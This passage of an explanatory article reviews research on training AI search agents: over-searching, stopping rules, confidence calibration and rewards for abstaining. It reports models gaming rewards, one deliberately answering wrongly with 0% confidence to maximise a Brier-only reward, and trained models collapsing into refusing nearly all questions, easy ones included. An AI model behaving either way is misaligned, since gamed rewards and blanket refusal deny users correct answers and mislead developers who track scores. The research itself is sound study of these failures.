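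Most of these remedies would miss an assumption that the agent doesn't know it has made. The Marlow agent found a page that looked useful, so a rule about useless results wouldn't stop it. If it was 95% sure, it wouldn't reflect, and it couldn't list its choice of the Leeds firm as an assumption without realizing there was another candidate. A harness could search for other companies of the same name before every answer about a company, however confident the agent is. But the developer would have to anticipate that kind of mistake, and the harness would run the extra search even when the name is unique.

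## Trials of training

Developers can also retrain the model. They usually train search agents by reinforcement learning with an *outcome reward*. The model attempts each training question several times, and each attempt scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score doesn't depend on how many searches the agent ran or whether the evidence supported its answer.

### Searching too much and committing too soon

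*SAAS* trained an agent this way and tracked its searches. By step 50 of training, the agent searched on almost every question. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence kept rising, to about half. Yet the share of questions it could answer from memory also rose, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, seems to show the opposite. Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, to search document collections. On 87 questions where the model found every necessary document both before and after training, its accuracy rose from 53% to 71%. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the number of searches it made after finding all those documents fell from 134 to 57.

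The trained agent also learned to answer from partial evidence. One question had five requirements, and the original model searched for all of them until it reached its limit of 200 steps without answering. The trained agent answered after 57 steps in one attempt and after 7 in another, without confirming the last requirement.

Both results can be true because the agents searched different amounts before training. An agent that seldom searches gets more answers right when it searches more, and an outcome reward does not penalise the useless searches it adds. GLM 4.5 Air already searched too much, and a run that reaches the step limit without an answer scores zero. Suppose it has an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and if it continues, it has a 40% chance of confirming the right answer before it runs out of steps. Answering now has an expected reward of 0.6 and continuing has an expected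 reward of 0.4, so training favours the unconfirmed answer. Far from the limit, another search does not lower the reward, so the agent has no incentive to stop.

The same agent can both search too long and stop too soon. Even after training, the Databricks agent ran most of its searches on those 87 questions after it had found everything it needed. Databricks interprets the early answers as a flexible stopping rule, but stopping at 7 steps in one attempt and 57 in another could also be inconsistency. The trained agent also gave up early more often. In one case it stopped after 13 searches without an answer, although its results contained the statistics it needed and it only had to do some arithmetic. Databricks suggests it may have learned a false link between short runs and right answers.

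### Penalizing only needless searches

Charging the agent for every search is the obvious remedy, but it failed when the *SAAS* researchers tried it. The agent cut necessary searches as well, its accuracy fell below that of the agent with the plain outcome reward, and training collapsed around step 250. Their own method first estimates how much searching each question needs:

1. The current version of the agent makes several attempts at the question with search switched off and several with it switched on.
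2. If at least two attempts succeed without search, every search on that question costs a small penalty.
3. If attempts succeed only with search, the successful attempt with the fewest searches sets a minimum, and only searches beyond it cost anything.
4. If the attempts don't settle the matter, searches are free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, so the agent can't raise the score of a wrong answer by searching less. It also starts only once accuracy has stopped improving. Without this delay, the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 45.8% to 40.9%.

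For the 7-billion-parameter model, the averages over seven sets of questions were:

| Training method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Redundant searches | Needless searching on questions answerable from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 18.9% | 82.8% |
| StepSearch | 47.6% | 1.69 | 24.3% | 99.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 19.5% | 100% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 6.3% | 45.9% |

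The method in *SAAS* reduces over-searching with little loss of accuracy. However, it sets the standard by the correct attempt with the fewest searches, which may have succeeded by luck. If a question needs two facts and one attempt looks up the first and correctly guesses the second, an attempt that looks up both scores lower. The method could therefore train agents to answer without checking enough. The researchers measured accuracy and excess searching, but not whether the evidence supported the answers.

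### Pairs of cases that differ in one fact

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained models on the decision to stop. Examples of successful runs alone can teach a model the wrong lesson, such as stopping whenever a conversation gets long. CaRT instead uses pairs of nearly identical cases, one with the decisive fact and one without it. For medical diagnosis, the procedure was:

1. GPT-4o plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient.
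2. After each answer, another model, Llama 3.1 8B, makes 50 attempts at a diagnosis from the conversation so far. The share it gets right is the success rate.
3. The researchers look for a question that raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and label the conversation up to that point "stop".
4. GPT-4o replaces that last question with a different one, and repeats this until the success rate is below 30%. The new version gets the label "continue".
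5. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each label, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, learns to produce the explanation and the decision.

In an invented pair of conversations, a patient describes several spells of a racing heart and breathlessness. In one, the patient answers the doctor's last question by saying that each spell comes with a sudden fear of dying and passes within minutes, and the success rate jumps from 20% to 80%. In the other, the doctor's last question is about a family history of diabetes, which the patient doesn't have, and the rate stays at 20%. The conversations are equally long, so the model can't use length to tell when to stop.

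Liu and colleagues compared each model with a rule that always stops after that model's average number of questions. The untrained model and one that learned from ordinary examples did about as well as this rule, while the model trained on pairs led to more correct diagnoses. On skin conditions, which it had not been trained on, it kept a smaller advantage, while the other two models did worse than the fixed rule. In a separate test on competition mathematics, CaRT got more answers right with less reasoning.

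On 102 test conversations, half with the decisive fact and half without, the untrained model made the right decision 57% of the time. Training on pairs without written explanations raised this to 85%, but training with them raised it only to 66%. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations still improved the model's internal representations, because a simple classifier using those representations scored 77% rather than 65%. But that comparison used only about 31 conversations, too few to establish a difference.

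The evaluation also left out conversations in which the doctor never found enough information for Llama to reach even a 10% success rate. CaRT learned to stop when it had enough information, but the tests don't show whether it would give up if the decisive fact was never going to appear.

### Rewards for honest confidence

An outcome reward gives a guess the same score whether the model states 60% confidence or 99%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence with each answer and subtract a *Brier score*, the squared gap between that confidence and the result:

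reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.998 | −0.903 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Inflating the confidence from 60% to 95% gains 0.16 when the answer is right and loses 0.54 when it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

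p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence is accurate and grows as the confidence becomes too high or too low. The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer just because its confidence is easier to state accurately.

If a reward uses only the Brier score, with no term for correctness, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested such a reward. Accuracy fell from 31% to 0.6%, while the calibration error was less than one percentage point.

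Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that each came with eight paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They also tested it on six other sets of questions. The calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Method | Calibration error, training task | AUROC, training task | Calibration error, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
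|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Outcome reward plus a separate trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on the training task was almost the same, 63.0% with the outcome reward and 62.1% with the new one. Asking the outcome-trained model to reason about its uncertainty, without retraining it, lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

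Much of the improvement on the training task didn't require training, however. The outcome-trained model was right 63% of the time, so a program that replaced every stated confidence with 63% would have a calibration error near zero. Its Brier score would be 0.23 (0.63 × 0.37), compared with 0.37 for the model's own statements and 0.21 after the new training. But giving every answer the same confidence can't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is the more important result.

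Training could also have an advantage on new tasks, where a fixed confidence of 63% would be badly wrong if the model could answer only a tenth of the questions. But Damani and colleagues found that the trained model's confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points on such tasks, and that it was sometimes highly confident in several contradictory answers. When they trained on mathematics instead, the separate classifier was as well calibrated as the trained model on mathematics problems and better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67).

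### When abstaining becomes a habit

A model that states its confidence can still attempt every question. *BAPO* (2026) found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning almost never answer "I don't know". An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, gives them no credit for doing so.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave search agents a small reward for abstaining. With a reward of 0.05, an agent that maximized its expected reward would abstain only when its chance of being right was below 5%. An agent trained from scratch with that reward abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right.

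The training method probably contributed to this, because it compares attempts at the same question and rescales their scores. If four attempts abstain and four give wrong answers, the scores of 0.05 and 0 become +1 and −1, so the small reward for abstaining has as strong an effect as the difference between right and wrong answers would. Early in training, the model is rarely right, so many groups contain only abstentions and wrong answers, and it can learn to abstain before it learns to search.

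Agents that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples did not collapse in this way. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving these agents a reward for abstaining that varied with the question. They measured p, the rate at which an earlier version of the agent got each training question right, and set the basic reward at 1 − p^0.2. This reward is about 0.45 for a question with a 5% success rate and 0.04 for one with an 80% success rate. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the agent abstains too often overall and raises it when the agent abstains too rarely.

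| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Varies by question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The varying reward removed more than a third of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points. That is a good trade-off, but Zhang and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.2 by comparing results on the same question sets, and they tested only one 7-billion-parameter model.

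The penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests can backfire in training. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Abstention as an Action* that, under certain conditions, such penalties push a model towards refusing every question. If the model answers a question with probability s, the training signal about whether to answer is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when s is 0.5 but about 0.001 when s is 0.001. If most training questions are so hard that answering every question loses points overall, the model learns to answer less often, even when questions are easy. Once it rarely answers, it has few chances to discover that it would have been right. Developers usually add a term to the training that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the factor s(1 − s) weakens that pull too. Meanwhile, the average score rises from below zero towards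 zero, so a developer who watches only the score would think training was going well.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability stayed at 1.000, so that signal had caused the model to refuse the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

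To prevent this collapse, Che and colleagues make the model answer every training question and report its confidence, and apply the threshold for abstaining only when people use the model. They combine the Brier score with a reward for correctness, as Damani and colleagues do, but give correctness twice the weight. With equal weights, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence would at first earn no more reward by getting more answers right. With this method, the smaller model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they deliberately built training sets on which answering everything loses points, and they used short factual questions without tools, so we don't know how often search agents would collapse for this reason.

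Anthropic had a similar worry, that the model would become lazy, and partly for that reason left out the impossible tasks that might have reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

### Training agents to ask

Some researchers train models by rewarding them for asking good questions. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) began by measuring which details matter most in reports of software problems. Removing up to three kinds of information from the reports lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar details of the failure seemed to matter most, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

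A question about an important detail is still useless if the user can't answer it. Someone who reports a bug can probably say which web address appears in an error message, but not what is in the program's internal cache. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore rewarded questions that asked for important information, that a user could plausibly answer, and that didn't repeat each other or the bug report.

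CLARITI is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write questions for a separate coding agent. The agent solved 36.8% of the problems with CLARITI's questions, the same as with GPT-5's questions and 88% as many as it could solve with full reports. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem, and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

The training taught the model what to ask, but the test didn't measure whether it knew when to ask. Every report had a gap, so asking was never a mistake. The model also asked all its questions before the coding agent started work, whereas Trinh and colleagues found that agents discover most gaps only while they work. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report, which may contain more than a real user would know.

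### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A model can learn to predict its own accuracy by learning which topics it tends to get right, as an outside observer could, or by learning to recognize something in its own state that usually accompanies right answers. To find out which happens, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right before they answered it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics the researchers had held back.

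However, the trained confidence often followed something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues also measured *output consistency*, which is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it gives every option the same probability. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours. Its accuracy on the question is 97% if that option is right and 1% if it is wrong. Confidence that follows consistency would be equally high in both cases.

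On arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On unfamiliar medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and 0.81 with their accuracy. It never put its chance of being right below 25%, the rate for random guessing, although it reliably chose the same wrong option on many questions. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency when they answered science or medical questions. Models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to those in training.

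This makes sense because a model can encode a false belief as firmly as a true one, and there may be no internal sign of the difference. It fits the finding by Cheang and colleagues that errors from misleading associations look much like right answers inside a model. A good average correlation can therefore hide the most dangerous errors. Having the model answer several times and abstain when its answers disagree wouldn't catch these errors either, because it gives the same wrong answer each time.

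The ten models were fairly small and answered without reasoning or tools. Unlike them, an agent that searches might find evidence against its first belief. But if the Marlow agent chooses the Leeds firm in every attempt, this kind of training could make it report high confidence in that choice. To learn to be less confident, it would probably need training examples close to the task, in which names that seemed to have one owner turned out to have two.
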